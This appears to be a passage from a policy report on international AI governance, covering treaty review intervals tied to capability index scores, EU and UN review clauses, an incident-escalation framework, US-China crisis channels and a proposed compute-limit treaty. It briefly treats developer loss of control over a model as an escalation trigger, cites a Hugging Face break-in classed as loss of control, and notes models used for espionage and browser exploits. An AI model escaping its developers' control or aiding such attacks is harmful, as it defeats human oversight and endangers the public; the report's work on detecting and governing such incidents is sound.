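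OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A four-year review cycle could therefore miss more progress than separates these two models. GPT-4 could answer questions and write short programs. Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It also designed three working electronic devices from scratch.

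| Time between reviews | Example | Expected rise in points | Comparable gap between real models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | Ozone assessments | 56 | More than GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026), which is 48 |
| Three years | Peer reviews of nuclear safety | 42 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (September 2024) to Claude Fable 5.2, which is 41 |
| One year | Reports of the UN's AI panel | 14 | o3 (April 2025) to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026), which is 15 |
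| Six months | No treaty discussed so far | 7 | GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), which is 7 |

Progress has recently run ahead of the trend, which would have put the best score at about 168 in mid-November. Fable 5.2 reached 174, about five months ahead of the trend. Between June and November the best score rose by more than 11 points, a rate of nearly 28 a year. If that continued, the score would rise by about 110 points over a four-year review cycle and about 14 over a six-month one. Two models are too few to establish a new trend, and 174 is within Epoch AI's projected range, though at the very top. But if negotiators chose a review interval by assuming 14 points a year, it could allow twice as much progress between reviews as they intended.

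Index points are also only a rough guide to what models can do. When Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard it sets for employees. A 7-point rise might make a model much better at hacking even if it barely improves its office work. Reviewers would need to test for particular dangerous abilities as well as track the general score.

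More frequent meetings help only if decisions take effect quickly. Suppose a new AI limit took eight months to become binding, as the London limits on CFCs did, and a new danger appeared the day after a review. With a four-year review cycle, the new limit would take effect 56 months later, after the index had risen by about 65 points. With a six-month cycle, the wait would be 14 months and the rise about 16 points. Eight of those 14 months would come after the vote, so reviewing even more often would achieve little unless the parties also made new limits binding sooner.

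Parties could agree to hold a review whenever the best model score had risen by 7 points, and at least once a year. They would have to count models that companies use internally, because the leading laboratories have stronger systems than those they sell.

### Review clauses that governments have already adopted

Under Article 112 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission must consider every year whether to change the Act's lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. It must also evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

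The Commission can itself change the Act's list of high-risk uses and the amount of computation, now 10²⁵ operations, above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Either the European Parliament, by a majority of all its members, or the governments in the Council, by a qualified majority, can block such a change within three months, or six if they ask for more time. A new prohibition needs ordinary legislation, which both must approve. Either kind of change binds all 27 countries without ratification, much like an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol. Revision can also loosen rules. In November 2025, long before the first full evaluation was due, the Commission proposed legislation to postpone the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

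The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention's Conference of the Parties is supposed to consult periodically and may consider amendments. The convention sets no interval between meetings, but a majority of the parties can call one. An amendment then needs the approval of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers and the acceptance of every party, so any single party can block it.

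The United Nations has the shortest cycle. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts that reports every year, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments discuss the findings. The resolution set the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither body can change a rule, and the UN has no limits on AI for them to tighten. The General Assembly can revise their mandates by vote, but that would not oblige any state to treat AI differently.

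### Deciding which incidents count

An incident trigger is a clause that requires action once an event meets agreed conditions. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed one by drawing on existing AI laws and on rules for epidemics, finance and nuclear accidents. Their framework sorts incidents into three groups: those that need international coordination ("escalate"), those that call for sharing information or offering help ("alert"), and those that need no international response ("discard").

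An assessor works through eight criteria in order. The assessor first checks whether AI helped cause the incident, and then whether the subject is within the agreement's scope, since governments may exclude military systems. Under the third criterion, three kinds of event go straight to escalation, even if nobody has yet been harmed: a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone steals a model's weights, or the developer loses control of a model. This copies the health regulations, under which a government must report any case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak.

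For other incidents, the assessor checks for earlier cases with the same root cause and judges any it finds together with the new one. The next criterion is the type and severity of the harm. Escalation normally requires harm at level 4 ("severe") or level 5 ("catastrophic") that also spreads across borders and needs international coordination to contain. The last two criteria cover permanent damage with effects in other countries, and near misses that reveal a weakness other systems may share.

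Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten cases. Five called for escalation, including a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that used Claude. Two were classed as alerts, and three needed no response. One alert concerned an exposed database from which researchers obtained 1.5 million access tokens in under three minutes. The harm was modest, but an attacker could have caused far more.

Existing laws would miss some of these cases. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets one of its thresholds at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage. It counts the theft of a model's weights only if death, injury or property damage follows. The EU AI Act also generally requires harm to have occurred. Such thresholds would trigger a response too late in an event like the Hugging Face break-in. The framework's third criterion would probably have led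 to its escalation as a loss of control on the day OpenAI noticed it.

Some harms never form a single incident. OpenAI reported that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. An incident trigger would always be active if any such harm set it off, and never active if it required a separate event. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing from banks, which accept a normal level of fraud and investigate when losses exceed it. If regulators took 0.07 percent as normal, for example, a rise to 0.1 percent that lasted three months could trigger a report. Companies would first have to define and measure the problem in the same way, which they do not do now.

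The framework does not specify who should decide whether an incident meets the criteria. It could be the government concerned, as under the Early Notification Convention, or an international official, as when WHO's director-general declares a health emergency. It could also be a panel of experts that any party could ask to examine an incident, which would prevent a government from suppressing a case by not reporting it.

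The parties would also have to decide what each result would require. An alert might require the government concerned to share technical data, and an escalation might require all parties to meet within two weeks, but neither would tighten a limit by itself.

### Exchanging data within a day or two

AI rules already set deadlines of 24 to 48 hours for the most urgent incidents. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents to the state, but only 24 hours to tell an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a first report within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. These reports go to domestic or European authorities. An international agreement could give a company 24 hours to tell its government, and the government another 24 to tell the countries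 at risk. The first message would have to be short, covering which system was involved, what it did, whether it was still running and which networks it had reached.

Another proposal, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, would have the two countries collect reports to identify patterns and correct failures. This would be slower than an emergency warning, but it could supply evidence for scheduled reviews.

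The existing lines between Washington and Beijing are poorly suited to a 48-hour exchange. Their defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice for a call, according to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Calls on the older hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The diplomats and officers on these lines also lack the expertise to judge an AI incident, and the two governments have no common definition of one.

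For this reason, several proposals call for establishing regular contact before setting up an emergency line. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for "a habit of talking". The last official dialogue on AI took place in May 2024, and Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, finds it remarkable that more than two years passed without another. Between May 2024 and June 2026, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose from about 129 to 162.

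Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain something practical. Officials who already knew each other could agree on definitions in advance and would be more likely to believe a warning. However, China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the American House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. An AI forum could be cancelled in the same way when the governments most needed it.

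### A treaty designed to change its own limits

The most detailed design for binding limits is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, and training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval and monitoring. Any collection of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, would have to be in a facility monitored by inspectors.

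The limits could change after the agreement took effect. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement and could admit other powerful states. Scher and colleagues want changes to require the consent of as few parties as possible, so that the agreement can respond quickly. While the council had only two members with equal votes, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. The other members of the coalition would have to accept what the two decided.

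A fixed limit on computation would weaken every year as training methods improved. If the computation needed to train an equally capable model fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. That is more than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of 2025 that the agreement's limit would have prohibited. To keep the same abilities out of reach, the council would have to lower the limit to about 10²³. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better training methods. This would slow the weakening of the limit, but compliance would be much harder to verify than the number of chips in a building.

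The Montreal Protocol suggests a way to tighten limits without a new decision each time. Its 50 percent cut in CFCs was to take place unless a large majority voted to stop it. An AI agreement could lower the limit on computation by a set amount every six months unless the council voted to keep the existing limit. If Washington and Beijing disagreed, the limit would still fall on schedule, whereas under ordinary rules it would stay the same while AI systems within it became more capable.

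### Where these designs could fail

States may refuse to join an agreement whose limits can tighten without their consent. Clauses that allow this were rare in the treaties that Bélanger and Morin studied, and the American government's current hostility to global AI rules makes one even less likely. Letting states opt out would make such a clause easier to accept, but if the United States opted out of a lower limit, that limit would not apply to most of the computers it was meant to cover. About 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

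A narrower power would be easier to accept. The parties could let a vote change only numbers, such as the limit on computation, and still require ratification for new duties. The vote could require the consent of the United States, China and a majority of the other members, which resembles the double majority for ozone. For emergencies, the parties could agree in advance on a few temporary measures, such as a 60-day halt to the kind of training that caused an incident, which would lapse unless the next review confirmed them. Chatham House's idea of drafting separate treaty texts beforehand would suit this approach, because governments would know exactly what they had accepted before any crisis began. The United States and China could still veto lasting limits, so the design would speed up agreement but would not make either country more willing to agree.

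Developers can also adapt to a threshold. A company could stop training just below 10²⁴ operations, or split one large project into several smaller runs and combine the results. If reviews depended on an index, a company could keep its best model private until after a meeting. An incident report might describe a loss of control as an ordinary software fault, which would take the case out of the framework at the first question. Judging related incidents together makes it harder to hide a pattern by reporting each incident separately, and several measures are harder to manipulate than one.

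Leaving room for judgement would also help, but it makes decisions less predictable. Gomez and colleagues escalated a case in which users of the Grok chatbot produced about 6,700 sexualised fake images an hour at the peak, although the case scored no higher than level 3 in any single category of harm. Most people would probably agree with that result, but a government facing an expensive halt to training would dispute a decision that departed from the written scale.

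The lack of independent data may be the most serious problem. For most kinds of incident, only the developer can see the early signs, and it has the least reason to report them. No trigger could have worked in the months before OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach. A legal duty to report would help, especially with penalties for failing to report and independent evaluators working inside the companies. Governments would also have to pass the information on, or an international panel would know only what each government chose to disclose.

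Even complete access to company records would leave gaps. Gomez and colleagues found that intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors had exposed a Russian influence campaign that AI companies' data would not have revealed. Models that anyone can download create a larger gap. In a test by Epoch AI, one such model, GLM 5.3, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If a criminal used the model this way, the developer would have no record of the attack, so the first report would have to come from the victim.
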